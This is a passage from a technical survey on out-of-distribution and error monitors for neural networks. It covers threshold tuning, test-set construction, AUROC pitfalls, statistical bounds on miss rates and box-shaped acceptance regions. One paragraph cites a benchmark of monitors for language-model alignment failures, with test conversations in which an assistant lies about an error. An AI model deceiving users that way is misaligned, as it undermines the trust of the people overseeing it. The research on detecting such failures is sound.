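The third and fourth rows show over-sampling, one of the two remedies Dang and colleagues tried. It repeats examples from the smaller group until the two groups are roughly balanced. The other remedy replaces F1 with the geometric mean (g-mean), the square root of recall times specificity. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is 0 regardless of how balanced the two groups are.

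A poor score makes the problem worse. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if the score is the same for every input, labelling everything positive, which for a monitor means rejecting everything, maximizes the expected F1, however rare the positives are. They also show that if the score is an accurate probability of error, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, a monitor tuned to maximize F1 should reject any output with at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule instead sets the threshold at $c$, the harm of a rejection relative to that of an error. The F1 threshold does not depend on $c$, and it shifts when the mix of inputs in the tuning set changes.

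### The 864 experiments

Dang and colleagues built 24 monitors from three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), two networks (a DenseNet and a ResNet) and four scores. The scores were confidence, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and the box method of Henzinger and colleagues with three boxes. They tested each monitor against nine threats:

- three sets of images with unknown classes
- three alterations (brightening, pixelation and blur)
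- three adversarial attacks, which make small changes computed to mislead the network

The experiments compared four tuning sets for each threat. All four contained ID images. One had nothing else, one added images of the threat under test, one added images of the eight other threats, and one added images of all nine. With 24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets, there were 864 experiments. The evaluation set always combined fresh ID images with fresh images of the one threat under test. The monitor's task was to reject wrong outputs, not OOD images as such.

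All the experiments were run with both g-mean and F1 with over-sampling in place of plain F1. F1 with over-sampling gave higher recall for every type of tuning set, while g-mean gave higher specificity and precision. F1 with over-sampling therefore suits systems in which missed detections do the most harm, and g-mean suits those in which false alarms are a serious problem.

The tuning set with ID images and the target threat, which requires knowing the threat in advance, ranked first with every remedy. But adding the target threat to a set that already contained the eight others made no significant difference, apparently because the target's images were too small a part of the set.

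Generic threats were a poor substitute. Tuning with them gave better results than tuning on ID data alone when the objective was over-sampled F1, but worse results when it was g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each approach, tuning on ID data alone with g-mean gave significantly better g-mean scores on the evaluation sets and no significant difference in F1. They recommend this method when the designer doesn't know what threats to expect. It still requires labels, because the search depends on which ID images the network misclassified.

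They illustrate the results with a Mahalanobis monitor for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, tested against FGSM, a simple adversarial attack. The monitor's ellipsoids have the same shape in every row below, and only their size changes.

| Added to the ID tuning data | Measure | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1, over-sampled | 45.1% | 2.9% |
| Target threat | F1, over-sampled | 31.9% | 9.1% |
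| Other threats | F1, over-sampled | 35.1% | 6.3% |
| Nothing | G-mean | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| Target threat | G-mean | 28.7% | 12.1% |
| Other threats | G-mean | 15.7% | 38.7% |

The last row shows how generic threats lead to worse thresholds. Some of them produce unusual images that the network still classifies correctly, so some correct outputs get very high scores. Tuning for g-mean raises the threshold to avoid rejecting those images, and the monitor then misses over a third of the errors. Other threats cause errors on images that look almost normal, which lowers the threshold for F1.

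With g-mean as the score, knowing the threat raised the result on the evaluation set only slightly in this example, from 0.787 to 0.791. Dang and colleagues suggest that tuning on ID data worked unusually well here because FGSM images closely resemble the originals. They also report statistical tests on ranks, which show that one tuning set consistently beat another but not by how much. The tests pool the four scores, so they don't show whether boxes are harder to size than ellipsoids, or whether a confidence threshold transfers better to a new threat.

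They also tested the threshold that accepts 95% of correct outputs, the usual choice in the literature. Thresholds tuned with g-mean had better recall, F1 and g-mean for all four tuning sets. But in the Mahalanobis example, they rejected between 16% and 32% of correct outputs. A system that can't tolerate that many false alarms has to use a quantile threshold and accept more missed detections.

### Newer evidence on shifted data

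A threshold set without any threat data can work very well if the score separates shifted inputs from ID inputs. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, studied a network that classifies recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Their OOD score, SITN, uses a generative model to turn a recording back into noise and checks whether the noise looks as expected. They set its threshold on ID validation data for a false-alarm rate of 1%. A second threshold rejects outputs with calibrated confidence below 60%. The shifted recordings had a sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz.

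| Monitor | ID: accepted | ID: accuracy | ID and shifted: accepted | ID and shifted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Every shifted recording is an altered copy of an ID one, so the two groups are the same size, and the percentages imply that SITN accepted fewer than 1% of the shifted recordings while the confidence threshold accepted about 90%. SITN also rejected 1.5% of ID recordings instead of the intended 1%, possibly because the test recordings came from different patients and so are not fully exchangeable with the validation data.

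This was an easy case for SITN, which ranked a shifted recording as more unusual than an ID one 98.9% of the time. For a mild filter that removed only the lowest frequencies, the figure was 60.4%, so no threshold could separate those recordings well from ID ones. The result is consistent with Dang and colleagues' advice to tune on ID data when the threat is unknown. The experiment didn't test whether knowing the shift would have given a better threshold, so it doesn't contradict their finding on that point.

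### Recalibration in service

Recomputing the quantile on recent inputs after conditions change can effectively disable the monitor when the system needs it. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the monitor rejects inputs that score above 1.64. If fog raises the mean to 2, the monitor rejects 64% of inputs. Recomputing the 95% quantile on the foggy images raises the threshold to 3.64, so the monitor again rejects only 5% of inputs, even if the network performs badly in fog.

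*Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (2024) describes an algorithm that continuously adjusts the threshold for anomaly detection, with statistical guarantees on both false alarms and missed anomalies as the data shift. An anomaly is not the same as a wrong output, however, so a monitor meant to catch wrong outputs needs some recent inputs with known answers before it adjusts its threshold.

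Unlabelled inputs are more useful as a warning. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) extends SafeML, a method that collects a batch of recent inputs and measures the statistical distance between their distribution and that of the training data. In earlier experiments, accuracy fell as this distance grew. Farhad and colleagues estimate the relationship on batches with rising shares of corrupted traffic-sign images, so that a distance measured in service can be converted into an expected error rate. The required batch size depends on the data. For a synthetic driving dataset, two methods gave 120 and 140 samples. Farhad and colleagues also suggest varying the acceptable level with the surroundings, for example by making a pedestrian detector's monitor stricter near schools.

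### A procedure for choosing the size

1. **Hold back data by recording.** Put whole drives, flights or patients in one set or another, because neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. Besides the training data, the designer needs a calibration set of ID inputs with known answers, and a separate test set that includes ID errors and any threats that the safety analysis has identified. If there are enough examples of a threat, some can go into the tuning data. Unrelated threats should stay out of it.
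2. **Fix the false-alarm rate first.** The fallback determines how many false alarms the system can bear, and this is the only one of the two error rates that ID data can guarantee. Set a conformal threshold on the correct outputs in the calibration set, and use the whole allowance, since with a given score a smaller region never misses more errors than a larger one.
3. **Measure missed detections on the test set.** If there are too many, the designer can look for a fallback that tolerates more false alarms, and then tighten the region. If no tolerable size catches enough errors, the score has to change.
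4. **Retune after any change to the network.** Retraining moves the feature vectors, so the old threshold no longer has a known false-alarm rate.
5. **Watch the rejection rate in service.** If a monitor calibrated on 999 ID inputs has a 5% target, it should reject about 50 of the next 1,000 independent ones. Chance variation in the calibration set and in the new inputs together gives a standard deviation of about 10, so a count above 70 is a reason to investigate. Label a sample of the recent inputs, both accepted and rejected, and raise the threshold only if the network turns out to be right on the ones that the monitor now rejects.

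## Testing whether the monitor rejects correctly

To measure missed detections, researchers need a test set containing inputs the monitor should reject. They identify those inputs either by an out-of-distribution (OOD) label or by checking whether the network's output was wrong. The choice affects how safe a monitor looks and which monitor looks best.

### OOD labels and error labels

Guérin and colleagues scored the same monitors both ways, using the same datasets, networks and kinds of threat as Dang and colleagues. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and the networks were a DenseNet and a ResNet. Each dataset had nine OOD sets (three with unknown classes, three altered and three attacked), which gave 54 scenarios across the two networks.

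They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every ID one, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. In the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The detector did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The missed errors are all on ID inputs. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the network is wrong on all of them, and its error rate on ID inputs is $e$, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of the errors:

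$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

A perfect OOD detector catches 93% of all errors when there are equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and the network gets 7.5% of the ID inputs wrong. But a system in service may receive far fewer OOD inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the network gets 5% of the ID inputs wrong, the same detector catches only 17% of all errors.

Altered images also cause false alarms. The brightness setting in these experiments lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.7% to 55.2%. In an equal mix of original and brightened images, a perfect OOD detector catches 88% of the errors, but 55% of its rejections are false alarms.

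Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: confidence, energy, each of these combined with ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues. For each pair, they used a statistical test to check whether one monitor was consistently better across the 54 scenarios. The boxes clearly caught the largest share of the inputs they should reject when error labels defined those inputs, but not when OOD labels did. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see with error labels. A designer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

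A monitor that rejects more inputs tends to catch more errors, so the boxes' high detection rate doesn't make them the best monitor for every system. The other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1 score, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is best at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Why misclassified training images make a monitor worse

The same experiments support leaving out misclassified training images when fitting a monitor, as the first box and activation-pattern monitors did. The ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In a two-dimensional map of the features, these images were often far outside the compact clusters formed by the correctly classified ones.

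A single such outlier can stretch a box, and the extra space lets in new inputs with features unlike those of correctly classified images.

Guérin and colleagues fitted one box per class with and without the misclassified images. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of rejections that were correct stayed at 68% after rounding, although the statistical test showed a slight drop. The gain in errors caught is small but consistent, and it needs no extra data. They tested only boxes, and a nearest-neighbour monitor with $k = 1$ might benefit less because it would add just a small ball around each misclassified vector.

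### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Once the test set has error labels, the designer can measure how much the monitor helps the system. Guerin and colleagues define safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost through future rewards. Let $R^S_f(x)$ be the total safety reward that follows the network's output on $x$, and $R^S_{f,m}(x)$ the same total with the monitor in place. $R^M$ is the corresponding reward for progress on the system's task, and $f^*$ is a network that is always right. Averaging over the inputs in the ODD gives

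$$SG = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f,m} - R^S_f\right], \quad RH = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{f,m}\right], \quad AC = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{f,m}\right]$$

Computing these averages requires a model of everything that could happen after each output, which designers rarely have. The usual simplification sets the safety reward to 0 for a missed detection and 1 otherwise, and the task reward to 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. On a test set, the three measures then become the shares of correct rejections, missed detections and false alarms.

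Dario and colleagues use this version for runway detection. Dividing safety gain by the network's error rate $e$ gives the detection rate, the share of errors that the monitor catches. Dividing availability cost by $1-e$ gives the false-alarm rate. These rates make monitors easier to compare across networks, while the original measures show how much hazard remains in the whole system.

Evaluating each decision separately can be misleading when one rejection affects what the system does next. Guerin and colleagues tested their drone monitor on 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and five altered versions of each. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they evaluated each landing site separately, but only a third when they evaluated the site the drone finally chose, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse ones.

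### Comparing the monitor with random rejection

If the network's error rate is $e$, a monitor that rejects a share $q$ of inputs at random catches a share $q$ of the errors. Its safety gain is $qe$, its availability cost is $q(1-e)$, and the error rate among accepted outputs remains $e$. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes this baseline as a curve on which accuracy among accepted inputs stays flat as the rejection rate rises.

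Any monitor's $q$ is the sum of its safety gain and availability cost, so published figures are enough to compare it with this baseline. Guerin and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results allow it. They tested two of their monitors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using test images with altered lighting. Both monitors used an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a vector from the training data. One used the classifier's features, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The third row shows the pedestrian monitor, evaluated frame by frame.

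| Monitor | Share rejected | Network's error rate | Safety gain | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier features | 22.8% | 32.5% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Autoencoder features | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.4% | 15.8% |
| Pedestrian monitor | 25.2% | 24.7% | 18.7% | 6.2% |

The monitor on classifier features was no better than random rejection at catching errors. The autoencoder monitor was a little better, but it had to reject almost half of all inputs. The pedestrian monitor caught three times as many errors as random rejection would have.

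Differences between monitors are hard to measure at low rejection rates. *ALARM* (2025), which studies anomaly detection in home videos, compares several uncertainty scores with random rejection. At rejection rates of 5% and 10%, its scores gave nearly the same accuracy because too few videos were rejected to tell the scores apart. In a test with 200 inputs, a 5% rejection rate leaves only ten rejections to compare.

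Random alarms are also a useful baseline for timing. *RESCUE* (2026) checks whether robot monitors raise each alarm while the robot can still recover. For one robot model, about 73% of random alarms on recoverable failures came too late. The real monitors were also late in more than half of the episodes where the comparison was possible. On one set of tasks, one monitor's timing was within the range expected from random alarms.

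### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

The ranking probability in most benchmark tables is also called the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it averages over every possible threshold, but a deployed monitor uses only one.

Two monitors can each have an AUROC of 75% but score errors differently. With monitor A, half of the errors score higher than every correct output, and the other half have the same distribution of scores as correct outputs. With monitor B, the errors are spread evenly over the upper half of the correct outputs' scores.

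| False-alarm rate | Errors caught by A | Errors caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

A system that can tolerate only 5% false alarms should use A, but the AUROC doesn't distinguish the two.

Which of two real monitors ranks higher can also depend on the measure. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) compared confidence with ODIN, which slightly alters each image before computing a confidence score. On four networks for CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet pictures as the OOD set, ODIN always had the higher AUROC. But at the threshold that caught 95% of OOD images, it rejected more ID images than confidence did on three of the four networks. On WRN-40, for example, ODIN had an AUROC of 87.8%, against 86.5% for confidence, but rejected 62.9% of ID images, against 58.1%.

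They also measure coverage at a required accuracy, the share of inputs that the monitor can accept while keeping the network's original test accuracy. This is closer to what a system designer needs. For a VGG16 network with house numbers as the OOD set, confidence had the higher AUROC (89.3% against 88.2%), but ODIN could accept slightly more inputs at the required accuracy (47.0% against 46.3%). *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise warns that a higher AUROC does not always mean a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

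The threshold can also fail on new data even when the ranking is good. *RESCUE* reports a monitor that ranked failures well but had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% after calibration to a 5% target on validation data. A test should therefore use the threshold the system will use, fixed before anyone sees the test data. The double-scoring measures of Li and colleagues don't meet this condition, because they use the thresholds that score best on the evaluation set.

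### When errors are rare

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that AUROC does not change with how common the inputs to reject are. But the value of a single rejection depends heavily on how often the network is wrong.

If a network has a 2% error rate on 10,000 inputs, 200 outputs are wrong and 9,800 are correct. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate correctly rejects 180 outputs and raises 490 false alarms, so only 27% of its rejections are correct. It accepts 9,330 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted outputs falls from 2% to 0.21%. Rejecting 670 inputs at random would catch about 13 errors and leave the error rate at about 2%.

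The next table keeps the same monitor and changes only the network's error rate.

| Network's error rate | Correct rejections | False alarms | Share of rejections that are correct | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 0.21% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 2.56% |

If the network makes errors more often on the test set than in service, each rejection will look more trustworthy in testing than it will be in service. This matters when the fallback is a human operator, because at an error rate of 0.1% the operator would find nothing wrong in 98 out of 100 rejected cases.

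### Building the test set

A useful test set has four groups of inputs:

| Group | Contents | When the monitor should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal data | New recordings from the ODD, in their natural proportions | When the output is wrong |
| New classes | Objects for which the network has no label | Always |
| Changed conditions | Fog, blur, low light and sensor faults at several strengths | When the output is wrong |
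| Hard ID cases | Rare, ambiguous or partly hidden objects from the ODD | When the output is wrong |

Only the nominal group gives estimates of the three measures for ordinary service, because the designer chooses how many inputs to put in the other groups. Pooling the groups gives a figure that depends on that choice. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of errors on new classes but 20% of errors on hard ID cases. Its overall detection rate would be 87.5% if nine tenths of the errors came from new classes, but 27.5% if nine tenths came from hard ID cases.

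Dario and colleagues report results separately for nominal runway images and for each of five alterations at three strengths. They split their data by runway, with 22 for training, 5 for validation and 79 for testing, so that near-copies of an image don't end up in different sets. This matters especially for a nearest-neighbour monitor, because near-copies in the test set would lie close to its stored vectors and make its measured false-alarm rate too low.

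The designer should also examine inputs just inside and just outside the boundary, for example by checking the network's outputs on nominal inputs with scores just above and just below the threshold. If $c$ is the harm of a rejection relative to an error, Chow's rule implies that the error rate close to the threshold should be about $c$. If $c$ is 0.1 but 40% of the outputs just inside the boundary are wrong, the accepted region is too large. If the error rate is the same deep inside the region as far outside it, moving the threshold won't help, and the monitor needs a different score.

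The designer can also test the monitor by altering one image gradually, for example by adding fog in small steps, and recording the steps at which the network first fails and the monitor first rejects the image. The steps in between are missed detections if the network fails first and false alarms if the monitor rejects first. These cases show where the boundary is wrong, but they don't give error rates in service because the designer chose them for being close to the boundary.

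### Checking the test itself

A mislabelled test set can make a good monitor look useless. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) audited a test that labelled memos as OOD even though the document classifier had trained on them. The detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, because it scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the classifier without memos, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%. AUROC also rose from 55.5% to 93.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 63.4% to 92.4% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

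The audit also describes a warning sign of this kind of leak. A classifier trained with labels separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly from the rest, while detectors fitted only to ID data do badly. In controlled trials, this sign appeared in 18 of 20 leaked settings and 1 of 32 clean ones. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found the sign in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. This suggests that standard benchmarks don't have this leak, though the evidence comes from a single-author preprint.

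Balachandran cites the NINCO paper's finding that, in some widely used OOD sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain objects from ImageNet classes. If a monitor accepts such an image, the evaluation counts a missed detection because the image is labeled OOD, even if the network named the object correctly.

Developers can look for leaks before they run the test. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of conversations used to test language-model monitors. A language model searched samples of the training data for the property that was supposed to make each test set OOD, such as an assistant that lies about an error. It usually found matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. The audit also checked that length and complexity alone didn't reveal which conversations were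 OOD.

*OOD-RL-Bench*, whose tests include a simulated lunar lander, shows the value of a fault-free control for systems that run over time. It labelled the later part of normal runs as faulty, and one detector still had an AUROC of 81.2%. The detector's score evidently changes during a run even when nothing is wrong. Across the benchmark's faults, the same detector had an AUROC of only 53.9% when faulty and normal runs were compared at the same moments.

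Tests of object detectors can leave out errors where the detector misses an object entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the benchmark built for VOS, BAM's baseline method, for not penalising unknown objects that the detector ignores. A monitor that checks each detected object can't reject one that the detector never reported. If the car needs to know about that object, the test has to count it as a missed detection.

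A very low AUROC can also be genuine. Henriksson and colleagues tested ODIN on four networks with the same training data and settings, using images of random noise, which none of the networks had seen in training. Its AUROC was 99.8% on one network and 5.5% on another. On the second network, ODIN nearly always scored the noise as more normal than real photographs. A result from one network is therefore weak evidence about a monitor on another, even with the same score and dataset.

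### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose a test contains $n$ independent dangerous inputs and the monitor rejects them all. If its true miss rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the monitor misses none of the $n$ inputs it should reject, the upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 inputs with no misses, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit rises to about $4.7/n$ with one miss and $6.3/n$ with two, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 470 or 630 inputs, respectively.

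A monitor that is good enough can still fail a test that allows no misses. With a true miss rate of 0.2%, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 300 inputs. A larger test that allows a few misses would reject fewer good monitors. The designer has to fix the number of inputs in advance, because adding more until the result looks acceptable invalidates the limit.

Errors on ordinary inputs take the most work to collect. If the network is wrong on 2% of these inputs, finding 300 errors means labelling about 15,000 inputs. Even then, if a monitor detects 270 of the errors, its estimated detection rate is 90%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

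Test frames are often not independent. At ten frames a second, 300 frames can come from 30 seconds of driving. If they come from ten drives and the monitor either catches or misses every frame in a drive, the test has only ten independent results. If the monitor misses nothing, those ten results support a miss rate below 26% at 95% confidence, whereas 300 independent frames would support a rate below 1%.

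The limit also applies only to the population the inputs came from. Three hundred correct rejections of foggy motorway images are no evidence about snow. Similarly, testing on 300 copies of images with artificial fog added doesn't show how the monitor handles real fog if real fog looks different. A monitor that rejects everything would also pass, so the same test has to include correct network outputs and measure how often the monitor falsely rejects them.

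### Keeping the accepted region inside two others

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, turn the safety goal into two requirements on the accepted region $A$. Let $O$ be the set of inputs inside the operational domain that engineers specify, and let $C$ be the set on which the network is certain. They require

$$A \subseteq O \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \subseteq C$$

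The first requirement means the monitor never accepts an input from outside the operational domain, even if the network's output is correct. The second means the monitor never accepts an input on which the network is uncertain. Designers can test the two separately because neither depends on how $O$ and $C$ overlap.

To test whether the monitor rejects inputs from outside the domain, the designer samples such inputs and looks for any that the monitor accepts. If the domain excludes snow, each accepted snowy image is a counterexample. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting a year of data from a fleet of cars with the same sensors. The cars could first use the network for driver assistance, while their owners drive in all reasonable conditions, and later for automated driving in a narrower domain. The recordings would then include natural examples from outside that domain.

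To test the second, the designer needs a measure of certainty that doesn't rely on the network's own confidence. Cheng and colleagues propose checking whether the output is correct and whether it stays the same under small random changes to the input. Suppose the network correctly reads a speed limit sign as 30, but reads 40 of 100 slightly altered copies as 80. The network is uncertain about this input, so the monitor should reject it. The check for correctness matters because a network can give the same wrong answer on every copy.

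Testing the monitor on a sample of inputs on which the network is uncertain puts an upper bound on the share of such inputs that the monitor accepts, while testing on a sample of accepted inputs puts an upper bound on the share of those on which the network is uncertain. These shares can differ greatly. In the example with a 2% error rate, the monitor accepts 10% of wrong outputs, but only 0.21% of accepted outputs are wrong.

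Sampling can disprove either requirement with one counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists, so Cheng and colleagues propose statistical tests that attach a level of confidence to each claim. They also suggest it may be enough to show that the network's error rate inside the accepted region is below a set limit. With a limit of 0.1%, this would take about 3,000 independent accepted outputs without an error. The monitor doesn't need to output accurate probabilities to pass.

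Some domains are impossible to check from images. If the system is allowed to operate only in Munich, a monitor that receives only images of the road is unlikely to distinguish Munich from another German city. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend defining the domain by features that can be analysed, such as the weather or the appearance of pedestrians. A separate rule on the car's position could restrict it to Munich.

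### What the standards leave to the designer

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, does not account for neural networks. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, reports that about two thirds of the standard's software techniques for the most serious hazards either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a misclassified pedestrian. According to Henriksson, neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800, then still in preparation, goes into detail on how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

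EASA is developing aviation guidelines that rely on a definition of the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that developers have no further guidance on how to write that definition, and proposes a framework for it. Without a clear definition, testers can't tell which inputs lie outside the domain, so they can't test the first of the two containment requirements.

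For cars, Henriksson proposes plotting the error rate among accepted outputs against the share of inputs the monitor accepts. The safety engineer can set the highest acceptable error rate, read off what share of inputs the monitor can accept at that rate, and decide whether that is enough for the car to function.

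## How the shape of the boundary produces false alarms and missed detections

Two monitors can have the same false-alarm rate for different reasons. If a monitor rejects good inputs because its boxes are slightly too small, enlarging them helps. But if the cause is a training set with no night images, boxes large enough to accept night images may also accept many wrong outputs. To find the cause, the designer has to check where the misjudged feature vectors lie relative to the boundary and the training data.

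### Empty corners

A box monitor checks each feature separately, so it accepts combinations of values that never occur together in training. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the box accepts values between −2 and 2. The vector (1.8, −1.8) lies inside the box, although the two features are nearly always close to each other in the training data. With correlation $\rho$, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is

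$$D^2 = \frac{h_1^2 - 2\rho h_1h_2 + h_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{3.24 + 6.156 + 3.24}{0.0975} \approx 129.6$$

so $D$ is about 11.4. For (1.8, 1.8), which is just as close to the sides of the box, $D$ is only 1.8. An ellipsoid monitor with a threshold of 3 accepts (1.8, 1.8) and rejects (1.8, −1.8), while the box accepts both.

If the features are Gaussian, this box accepts about 94% of ID vectors. An ellipse that accepts the same share has only 35% of the box's area. If the features were uncorrelated, the ellipse that matched the box's acceptance rate would have 95% of its area, so in two dimensions the empty space comes almost entirely from correlation. Rotating the features with PCA first removes the correlation and still lets the designer use boxes. Here, PCA gives the scaled sum and difference of the two features. The vector (1.8, −1.8) is more than 11 standard deviations from the mean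 in the scaled difference, so a box on the rotated features rejects it.

In many dimensions, boxes have large empty corners even if the features are uncorrelated. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of the cube around it:

$$\frac{\pi^5/120}{2^{10}} \approx 0.0025$$

The rest of the cube's volume lies outside the ball, towards the cube's 1,024 corners. The 400-fold ratio exaggerates the difference between two working monitors, because a ball that just fits inside a box accepts fewer ID inputs than the box does. If both accept 95% of inputs with ten independent Gaussian features, the box has about six times the volume of the ball.

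In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined what a network does with feature vectors in these corners. They define a corner as the part of a box where every feature is within a small distance $\delta$ of one of its limits, and call a corner "supported" if at least one training vector lies in it. A monitor with $k$ boxes and $d$ features has $k \cdot 2^d$ corners. Their MNIST monitor uses 40 neurons, so a single box has about 1.1 trillion corners, of which the 60,000 training images can support at most 60,000.

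A trillion corners are too many to test, so the method looks for the ones farthest from the training data. It turns each feature value into a short string of bits. With three bits, 000 means close to the lower limit, 111 means close to the upper limit, and 001 and 011 cover the values between. For two features, the corner with a low first value and a high second value is 000111. A training vector with the string 011111 differs from it in two bits. The method stores the training strings in a binary decision diagram, then discards every corner within a chosen number of bits of any training string. If the monitor has several boxes, the method also discards corners that lie well inside another box.

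For MNIST, Cheng and colleagues drew ten vectors from each of 1,000 unsupported corners and fed them to the rest of the network. The network often gave one digit a high probability, so adding a confidence threshold to the box would not have caught those vectors. They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, using a target probability of 0.1 for each digit on vectors from the corners. The box stayed valid because the earlier layers didn't change. The retrained network gave each digit a probability of about 0.1 on the corner samples, and its test accuracy rose from 98.80% to 98.84%. A confidence threshold could then reject vectors that the box wrongly accepted.

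These samples were feature vectors, and a given vector may not correspond to any image. Cheng and colleagues used gradient descent to find some images that produce such vectors, including an altered 1 that the network read as a 4, but the search became difficult when the corners were small. Their results show that empty corners can cause missed detections, but not how often this happens in operation.

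### Too many limits

If a new value and $n$ training values come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, ignoring ties. It is the smallest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the largest with the same probability, so it falls outside the training range with probability $2/(n+1)$. With $d$ independent features, the probability that at least one is out of range is

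$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$$

| Features | Training vectors in the box | Good inputs outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,000 | 12% |
| 64 | 100 | 72% |
| 512 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 512 | 20,000 | 5% |

Splitting 1,000 training vectors into ten clusters of 100 therefore raises the share of good inputs outside their own cluster's box from 12% to 72%. The false-alarm rate will be lower, since another cluster's box may still accept these inputs. Features are also rarely independent, and correlated features tend to go out of range together, so fewer inputs have any feature out of range. The average number of out-of-range features per good input is $2d/(n+1)$ whether or not the features are independent.

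This average helps explain why Yahiaoui and colleagues count the limits that an input oversteps instead of rejecting it at the first one. For CIFAR-100, they divide the 500 training images of each class into 22 clusters of about 23 images each. By the formula, a good image would overstep a limit in about 43 of the 512 pairs that form its own cluster's box on the last hidden layer. A hard box would be useless here, but the count can still work if OOD images overstep more limits than good ones.

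They also varied the number of clusters. Complete linkage is a clustering method that keeps clusters compact by merging them according to their farthest members. With this method, more clusters improved the detection of both near and far OOD images on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but made near-OOD detection slightly worse on CIFAR-100. They attribute the decline to noisy limits from small clusters. With single linkage, which often produces long, thin clusters, the number of clusters made little difference because splitting them hardly reduced the volume of the boxes. The k-means algorithm, which most box monitors use, did worse than complete linkage.

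A tighter shape tends to reject more good inputs. The tightest convex region around the training vectors is their convex hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if there are more features than training vectors, the hull is flat and a new vector almost never falls inside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new samples almost surely fall outside the hull on any dataset with more than 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside it even in a learned space of 64 features. Networks classify many such images correctly, so a monitor that accepted only vectors inside the hull would reject nearly every good input. A box can accept new good inputs because it includes empty space around the training vectors, but that space also lets it accept wrong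 outputs.

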